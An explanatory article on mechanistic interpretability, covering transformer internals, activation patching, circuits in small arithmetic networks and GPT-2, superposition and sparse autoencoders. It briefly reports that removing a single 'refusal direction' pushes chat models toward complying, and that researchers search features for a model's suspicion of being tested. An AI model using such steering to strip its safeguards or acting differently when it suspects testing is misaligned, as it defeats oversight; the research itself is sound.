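# Interpretability and the limits of understanding AI models from the inside

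## What is inside an AI model, and what understanding it could mean

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside AI models between input and output. It is needed because of how these models are made. A person writes the instructions in a conventional program and can usually say what each one is for. A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusted in small steps until the model became good at predicting text. Developers choose the procedure, the data and the overall design, but not the numbers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms either. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that a model's strategies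 "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Developers and interpretability researchers can look up every number in an AI model, but the researchers have only a partial idea of how it works.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Given some text, a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To produce a reply, software picks one piece according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

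Software splits text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding. When text comes in, software looks up the embedding of each token. These embeddings are the starting point of the residual stream, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the text. Every later layer reads from this list and adds to its numbers.

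A model's weights are numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. The model uses them to compute other numbers, called activations, from each text, so activations change with the input. The residual stream consists of activations.

A transformer has many layers, and each layer makes two additions to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write them roughly as follows, where h is the residual stream as the layer receives it:

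h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because each step only adds to the stream, the final state equals the embeddings plus the sum of every layer's contributions, leaving aside a rescaling step. Researchers can therefore study what a single component contributed to a prediction, an approach that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). These contributions are not fully separate, since each component computes its own from what earlier components added.

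Attention moves information from one token to another. A layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head's weights turn the residual stream into three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value, which holds the information to be moved. The head multiplies the current token's query with the key of each earlier token to get a score, then converts the scores into shares that sum to one. These shares determine how much of each token's value goes into the mix that the head adds to the current token's stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. A suitable head assigns most of its attention to "Sally", which makes "Sally" the likely next word.

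The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's residual stream by a table of weights to get a much longer list, applies a simple function to every entry (in the original design, it turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second table to return to the original length. The entries in the longer list are the neurons. Barez and colleagues say that, roughly, attention routes information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

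After the last layer, a table of weights converts the stream at the last token into one score per vocabulary entry, and the scores become probabilities.

### Why access to the numbers is not enough

Anyone can download the weights of many AI models, but people still call these models black boxes, and they mean different things by it. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state withholds how its system works. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or the mathematics behind it. The third is complexity that even experts cannot follow, because a learning algorithm uses a great many variables at once in a way that does not match how people reason.

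The distinction is useful because each source has its own remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and teaching (or hiring a specialist) makes up for a lack of expertise. Neither helps with complexity, which developers face even with full access and the relevant training, so a law that forced every company to publish its weights would not reduce it. Secrecy still matters for research. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies keep the weights of many leading systems private, so outsiders can often study only behaviour.

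Complexity can make a neural network hard to understand even when nothing in it is hidden. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) contrasts the code that trains a network, which can be under 100 lines long, with the millions of weights that training produces. Practitioners understand the code. They also have a complete description of the trained network, including every weight and operation, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how it tells a cat from a dog.

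They argue that the complete description lacks compactness. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, despite centuries of instructional books. They expect networks with broad abilities to be more like Go, because most of what such a network contains comes from the world, and much of the world consists of particular facts that no short formula generates. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one is red in a famous song.

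An older argument for optimism comes from David Marr (1982), who studied vision. He observed that nobody describes the gas in a bottle with one equation per particle. Temperature and pressure describe it at their own level, and physicists only need to show that the two descriptions are consistent. Neural networks may also have a middle level of this kind. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison carries over to brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Trained weights look more like brain cells than gas atoms in this respect. But this is only a reason to expect difficulty, and Lillicrap and Kording allowed that somebody might still find a compact language for trained networks. The search is at an early stage. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the field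 "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework or key concepts.

### Three levels of explanation

Some of the disagreement goes away once people specify what kind of explanation they want. Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

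The first level is what the device computes and why. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods makes no difference, that paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition, which is why the register adds rather than multiplies. The second level is the procedure, which consists of a way of representing numbers (say, ordinary decimal digits) and an algorithm (add the last digits first and carry). The third is the hardware, which may be cogs, transistors or the brain of a child doing the same sum. The levels constrain each other only loosely, so knowing one leaves much unknown about the others.

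The Aunt Sally behaviour, which researchers call induction, is one of the few language model behaviours that can be described at all three levels. If the current token occurred earlier in the text, the model raises the probability of the token that followed it then. This improves predictions because names and phrases recur in text, and training rewards good predictions. The procedure has two steps. First, the model marks every position with the token that came just before it, so the position of "Sally" carries the mark "Aunt". Then, at the second "Aunt", the model searches for positions marked "Aunt", finds "Sally" and copies it into the prediction. The third level is the hardware, which Ku and colleagues take to be a language model's artificial neurons and weights. Here it consists of two attention heads, both of which Elhage and colleagues found in a small transformer with two layers and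 no MLPs. A head in the first layer writes the marks into the residual stream, and a head in the second layer uses them. Barez and colleagues add that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models but works on the same principle.

Knowing what task a model performs is not enough to infer the procedure it uses, as addition shows. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark analyzed the internals of three mid-sized language models and found that these represent numbers as points on a helix. The proposed algorithm adds two numbers by manipulating the helices, somewhat like turning the hands of a clock, a procedure that has nothing in common with carrying digits.

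Most interpretability research takes place at the middle level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without it, only trivial answers are available: the representation is "the embedding vectors" and the algorithm is "the forward pass", meaning all the arithmetic from first layer to last.

The first level can still be informative without any look inside the model. Ku and colleagues describe how McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training objective alone that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even in tasks where this should not matter. GPT-4, a model from 2023, fit this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

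### Black-box and white-box methods

McCoy's experiment used a black-box method, which relies only on a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use its weights or activations. Black-box tests are quick, need few resources, and work on models whose owners keep the weights private. Their weakness is that two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model would keep scoring well on similar photographs, and the flaw would show only on photographs of fish without anglers. Black-box tests also can't show that a model lacks an ability, since a prompt that hasn't been tried might bring it out.

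Several kinds of methods try to explain models rather than only test them. Some researchers build models simple enough to read directly, such as short decision trees. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input, such as a word or pixel, influenced the output. Probes and lenses translate activations. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in them, and a lens is a fixed mathematical map that turns them into words. Mechanistic analysis breaks the network into parts, then proposes and tests a function for each. The parts may be heads, neurons, or the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of more readable components. Finally, researchers can use what the model writes about itself, including its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. This text is an output like any other, so reading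 it is a black-box method.

Sawant and Krejčí point out that neither attribution nor probing shows how a model uses information. Attribution shows that the output is sensitive to a word, but not what the model does with that word. A probe shows that the activations contain a piece of information, but the rest of the model may not use it. Researchers have to intervene in the model's computation to find out how it uses the word or whether it uses the information.

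### Ablation and activation patching

In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model runs, let the rest of the computation proceed normally, and measure the effect on the output. Neuroscientists do something similar when they use light to switch selected neurons in an animal on or off. In an artificial network, researchers can do this with a few lines of code and repeat it exactly.

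The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero or to its average value. If the model can then no longer continue repetitions, the component contributed to that ability. But the component's activation may never be zero on real text, in which case some of the damage comes from giving later layers unfamiliar input.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. Suppose one text mentions Aunt Sally, another mentions Aunt Mary, and both end on "Aunt". A researcher runs the Mary text and stores the output of one attention head, then runs the Sally text with the stored output in place of that head's own. If the prediction shifts from "Sally" to "Mary", that head carries the information about which name to repeat. The two texts are identical except for the name, so the experiment separates the effect of the name from the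 effects of grammar and topic.

The usual measure is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch brings about:

recovery = (patched − original) / (other run − original)

Suppose "Sally" scores 4 points higher than "Mary" in the original run and 4 points lower in the other run. If the patch changes Sally's lead from 4 to −2, recovery is (−2 − 4) / (−4 − 4), or 75%.

Researchers need separate experiments to test whether a set of components is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient. The set is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can still produce the behaviour when the experimenter replaces all other activations with those from a different run. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one task. Barez and colleagues report that the circuits researchers find are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once,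 and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. One reason is redundancy. When a model has several routes to the same answer, blocking one may change very little, so a component the model normally uses can look unimportant.

### Four tests of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. This definition contains two tests. The first is whether a person can predict what the model will do on new inputs. The inputs must be new because an explanation can easily fit the examples that suggested it. The second is whether the person can change the model's behaviour as intended without altering its other behaviour.

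Lillicrap and Kording suggest a third, harder test. A good enough description of a trained network would let someone write an equally capable one directly as code, with no training. This is far out of reach for a large model, but researchers can apply the idea to a single part by replacing it with a reconstruction based on the explanation and measuring how much of the model's performance comes back. On the usual scale, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than deleting the part, and 1 means the model performs as well as before.

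The fourth test is whether a person can grasp the explanation. A list of ten million accurate statements about a network might be enough to rebuild it, yet leave readers understanding it no better than they would from its weights. Barez and colleagues propose to measure this by experiment, as the difference in how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with and without the explanation.

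An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Chat models refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream (a fixed pattern across its numbers) was enough to steer this behaviour. Adding the pattern pushed a model towards refusing, and removing it pushed the model towards complying, which clearly passes the second test. But Barez and colleagues caution that the direction need not be the only or the complete representation of refusal, which may extend over many layers and components. The direction also does not explain how the model gets from the words of a request to a refusal, so nobody could rebuild that computation from it. Conversely, researchers may identify a mechanism correctly and confirm it by intervention, yet still not be able to control the behaviour reliably, because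 other parts of the model can take over when they change that mechanism.

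## Small networks explained in full

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation with networks that do one small mathematical task. For these tasks, they know the right answer for every possible input and can usually test them all. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

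There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. For a long time it got only the training pairs right. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The network could not have made it by memorising the training pairs alone, so it must have learned some general method.

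### Adding by rotation

The network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. In a smaller case with modulus 7, each step is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4°, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This is correct because 3 + 6 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The network doesn't have to subtract the 7 separately because a full turn leaves the cosine of an angle unchanged, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* explains.

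The embeddings contain the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself. To add angles in this form, the network uses two identities from school trigonometry. Here w is the size of one step:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

In the example, the first line is (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78), or about −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. The attention and MLP layers compute these sums. The final weights then give every possible answer c a score, using a third identity:

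cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, but wrong answers can come very close. With modulus 113 and steps of 1/113 of a turn, an answer off by one scores 0.998. The network solves this problem by using several circles with different step sizes and adding up their scores. Each circle's step size is w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is called the frequency.

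With modulus 7, there are three distinct frequencies. For a = 3 and b = 6, they give these scores:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

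A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. Modulus 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, but the trained network uses only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The choice is partly due to chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies a simpler network without attention, traces the frequencies a network adopts to its random initial weights.

### How ablations confirmed the algorithm

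Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. The rotation formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple combination of waves of a single frequency.

Such a close fit could still be a coincidence, so the researchers tested the explanation by altering the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network's predictions clearly worse. Removing everything except the five improved them, reducing the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by 70%. The researchers also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with values calculated from the formula, and accuracy did not change. This is the reconstruction test from the previous section, and the explanation passes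 it for most of the network.

The explanation also helped the researchers understand grokking. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies at earlier stages of training. The rotation mechanism had developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. That performance jumped afterwards, when a part of the training procedure that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers.

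### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that many other networks trained to add in this way use a different algorithm. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one standard and one with its attention fixed to give every token equal weight. Both arranged the numbers in circles and learned the task. The standard transformer used the rotation algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, while the other used an algorithm they call the pizza.

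The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 7 + 11 all give 6, and the halfway points of these pairs all lie on the line from 3 to 9. Every other sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only needs to find which line the halfway point is on. This requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that turn negative numbers into zero, whereas the clock algorithm needs to multiply the two inputs, which attention can do.

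Two results showed the difference. If only the average of two embeddings matters, a small change to one has the same effect on the output as the same change to the other. In the network with fixed attention, the two effects were 99% similar, compared with 33% in the standard network. The fixed-attention network was also less confident when the two numbers were far apart on the circle. The pizza algorithm has this weakness because the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre of the circle, where all the lines meet. Combining several circles compensates for this, and the network's accuracy rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three.

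Nanda and colleagues had described their network correctly. But a circle in the embeddings and perfect answers are not enough to identify the algorithm, because the clock and pizza algorithms both produce them. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention, networks switched rather abruptly from pizza to clock. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings by the researchers' strict criterion, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for future work.

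A network can also look unreadable because researchers analyze it with the wrong mathematics. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use waves of every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks use only a few frequencies when one orders the numbers as successive powers of a suitable base. This ordering turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 3 (the first power) by 6 (the third), one adds the exponents and gets the fourth power, which is 4.

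### Three explanations of the same networks

Researchers have also disagreed about networks that have the same design and do the same task. The networks have one layer of neurons and no attention. Their task is to work out which single shuffle of five objects has the same effect as doing two given shuffles one after the other. The 120 possible shuffles form what mathematicians call a group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a generalisation of the rotation algorithm in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle as a matrix, a table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. They argued that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. They had good evidence for this, since two patterns it predicted explained 85% of the variation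 in the output scores, and removing those patterns ruined performance. Networks that started from different random numbers learned different sets of matrices, but all seemed to follow the same general scheme.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. Instead, each input contributed only a few distinct values to a neuron, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. In one type of neuron, the contributions of the two inputs cancel exactly when the combined shuffle moves the first object to the fifth place. If they do not cancel, the network can rule out that move. There are 25 possible moves (five objects, five places), and knowing which ones occur identifies the shuffle. The set of shuffles that share a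 given move is called a coset.

This account could also explain most of the earlier evidence, because the number of cosets that two shuffles share correlates with the scores that the matrix account predicts. Stander and colleagues therefore tested their account by intervening on the network. Reversing the sign of one input's contributions reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only cancellation matters. When they replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value, the network's loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

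*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the multiplication step as a black box. Stander and colleagues had described when the contributions cancel, but many different sets of values would cancel in those cases, including some that would make the network perform badly.

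Both had overlooked a small set of points. In the most common case, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the matrices only rearrange them. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, including a point paired with itself, so it has at least 25. This structure produces both the matrix patterns and the cosets. It also explains why the networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The rarer kind needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

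Wu and colleagues found gaps in the explanations by trying to turn each one into a mathematical proof of the network's accuracy. The coset account never yielded a useful guarantee. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, but gave no guarantee for about half. When they inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks did deviate from the explanation, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results again favored that account. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weaker evidence for it than it had seemed.

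### A circuit in GPT-2

Language models pose a further difficulty, because nobody can write down the full task or test every input. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied one narrow behaviour of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences.

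The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affected the prediction, then for heads that affected those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

- **Duplicate token heads** detect that "John" has occurred before.
- **Previous token heads and induction heads** provide the same information by another route, using the mechanism from the Aunt Sally example.
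- **S-inhibition heads** pass this information on, which steers later heads away from "John" (the S stands for subject).
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- **Negative name mover heads** do the opposite and lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes.
- **Backup name mover heads** take over if the name movers stop working.

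To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The full model scored "Mary" 3.56 points above "John", and 87% of this gap remained after the replacement. But the test left the MLPs intact, and the model could not do the task without them. Wang and colleagues did not investigate what the MLPs contribute.

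Disabling all the name movers should have broken the circuit, but to the researchers' surprise, the lead fell by only 5%. Eight backup heads had taken over the copying, and some of them had been doing something different before. Ablation can therefore change the mechanism that a researcher is trying to observe.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues did not rely on the 87% figure alone. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the full model about as well, so they also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the heads were chosen at random or a whole group was removed. But a search for the worst case found combinations of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 87% of the original lead, so the circuit is still missing something.

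Knowing the circuit helped to predict a mistake. The circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that people could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

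### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train the network to be easier to read from the start. In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream, and a single weight can play a part in many circuits. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each component then has few connections, and a researcher can follow them one by one.

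To measure the benefit, the researchers removed as much of each network as they could while it still performed a simple task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since deleting only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the network, severely damaged performance on the task. More accurate circuits needed more connections.

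*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a July 2026 follow-up, examines single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable function of their own, far more than in ordinary models. The weights set to zero need no explanation. But there is reason for caution, because in the group-multiplication dispute two teams described individual neurons correctly and still missed how they worked together.

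Sparsity reduces capability. The follow-up says only that such models retain "some language modeling capability". The 16-fold figure doesn't reflect this loss, because it comes from comparing models that predict text about equally well. Sparse models also don't explain the ordinary models people use. OpenAI's researchers tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. If the translation is accurate enough, a circuit in the sparse model could serve as a guide to the ordinary one.

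### The problem of scale

The addition network shows that a trained network can have a short and nearly complete explanation, even though nobody designed its algorithm. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Stander and colleagues list the advantages they had: a small network, access to every possible input, and a task that mathematicians already understood very well. Researchers have none of these with a large language model. Even with these advantages, Stander and colleagues found the work difficult, and the circuits surprised them.

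The amount of work is another obstacle. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual analysis to explain a one-layer network trained on one task, and expected larger models to require automated methods. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version of their model, Wang and colleagues again found that a small number of heads had most of the direct influence on the prediction. Some of these heads did not attend to either name, however, so even for this one behaviour the earlier explanation did not fully apply.

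## Splitting large models into features and tracing circuits

The GPT-2 circuit does not cover the MLPs. The obvious parts to examine there are neurons, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models rarely match one clear concept. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Some researchers dispute that neurons need splitting, but much of the work on large models since 2023 has looked for smaller parts with clearer meanings.

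### Why a neuron may stand for several things

One can picture a list of activations as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern across the list, like the pattern that steers refusal. Researchers call a direction that stands for one concept a feature. A famous example comes from word embeddings. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives roughly the embedding of "queen", which suggests that gender has a direction of its own. When several features are present, their patterns W add up, each multiplied by its strength x:

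activations = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

A later layer can measure one feature by multiplying the activations entry by entry with that feature's pattern and adding up the products. The measurement is exact if all the features' directions are perpendicular, but a space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions. Each neuron would then take part in many patterns, which would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic.

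The price is interference: because the directions overlap, one active feature makes others look slightly active. Elhage and colleagues studied when this price is worth paying. They trained tiny networks to compress five numbers into two and then recover all five. Each number was the strength of an artificial feature, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others. In the formulas, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants:

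compressed = Wx

recovered = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The result depended on how often the features were present. When they were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

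The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Suppose all five directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, at full strength. The measurement gives 1 for this feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and subtracting 0.31 from every value beforehand removes the neighbours too. Now suppose the first and third features are both active at full strength. Each measures only 0.19, while the second, which lies between them and is absent, measures 0.62. After the subtraction and ReLU, only the absent feature is left. The scheme works well only if features seldom occur together. It also needs ReLU, and networks without ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

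In an even smaller case, with two features and one dimension, the network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two in opposite directions. It switched abruptly between these solutions as the features became rarer or their importance changed. Elhage and colleagues also found that a network can do simple calculations on features in superposition, such as taking absolute values. They suggested that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. But they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they had no definition of a feature that fully satisfied them.

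### Sparse autoencoders

If few features are active at once, it is often possible to work out which ones produced a given list of activations. This is the task of a sparse autoencoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the standard version with two equations. The first is the encoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here x is a list of activations, such as one token's residual stream. Each row of the table W_enc tests for one pattern, and the b terms are constants that training adjusts. The result z is much longer than x, with one entry per feature, and nearly all its entries should be zero. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features:

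x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training adjusts both tables to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all feature activations, multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts to look for. They label the features afterwards, mostly by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly.

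The loss needs both terms. Without the second, as *Methodological disaster zone* points out, the autoencoder could learn to copy its input, which would teach us nothing. Extreme sparsity is no better. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active feature at a time, each standing for a single point in the space. The penalty also has the side effect of shrinking all activations. They replaced it with a simpler rule, TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

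Researchers quickly scaled the method to larger models. Anthropic's list of its interpretability research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, dates its work on a one-layer transformer to October 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, to May 2024. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, but only 12 million became active in a sample of ten million tokens. In June 2024, OpenAI's Gao and colleagues reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, with only 7% inactive. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

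Gao and colleagues warn that features can seem easier to explain than they are. One feature became active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" would score well on a common automated test, which mostly measures whether a label covers the cases where the feature is active, even though the word also occurs in many texts where the feature is inactive. Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in some comparisons with simple baselines.

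They are still used, mainly to search for suspicious behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, the company's researchers typically start from a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, then look for active features connected to, say, distress or a suspicion of being tested. Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words.

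One experimental remedy is to average the residual stream over a whole message before training the autoencoder. In one example, a small open model was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and wrongly answered 95. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version turned up features for wrong answers to number puzzles. A Claude model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the more complete description of a message 77% of the time. They worked less well for picking the right message out of ten, with 74% correct compared with 95% for ordinary features, which often contain the message's exact words.

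### Measuring what the features leave out

The reconstruction is never exact, and what is missing may matter. To find out, researchers apply the reconstruction test, putting the reconstruction in place of a layer's activations. They often report the result as a percentage:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" means the loss after setting the whole layer to zero, which almost destroys the model. Suppose it is 13, the original loss is 2 and the reconstruction gives 3. The loss recovered is then 10/11, or 91%, although a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe decline for a language model. In a July 2024 forum post, the researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that such percentages give many people a false impression. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is also much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction in loss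 takes more training than the last.

The alternative is to measure how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts equally badly. Gao and colleagues give both figures for the 16-million-feature dictionary of GPT-4. The loss recovered was 98.2%, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Bushnaq knew of no better value, and guessed that most sparse autoencoders reached between 1 and 10%. These values are for a single layer. Studying how features interact requires reconstructions in several layers, which can add to the damage.

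A model trained with a tenth of the computing power can still do a great deal, so the 10% does not mean that the dictionary contains a tenth of what GPT-4 knows. Nor can the figure be used to tell which abilities suffered. Researchers who replied to Bushnaq agreed that percentages against a zero baseline are misleading, but one pointed out that converting to computing power is difficult because it requires data on how loss falls as similar models receive more training. The same researcher thought autoencoders could be useful despite the lost performance. A good score wouldn't show that an autoencoder explains the model, since the model's raw neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly and explain nothing.

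Another way to shrink the gap is to change the model. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark kept the autoencoder fixed and gave the language model a little extra training to work with it. This cut the loss in performance by 30 to 55%, according to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics. But the features then describe the adapted model, which differs slightly from the one people use.

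### Replacement models and attribution graphs

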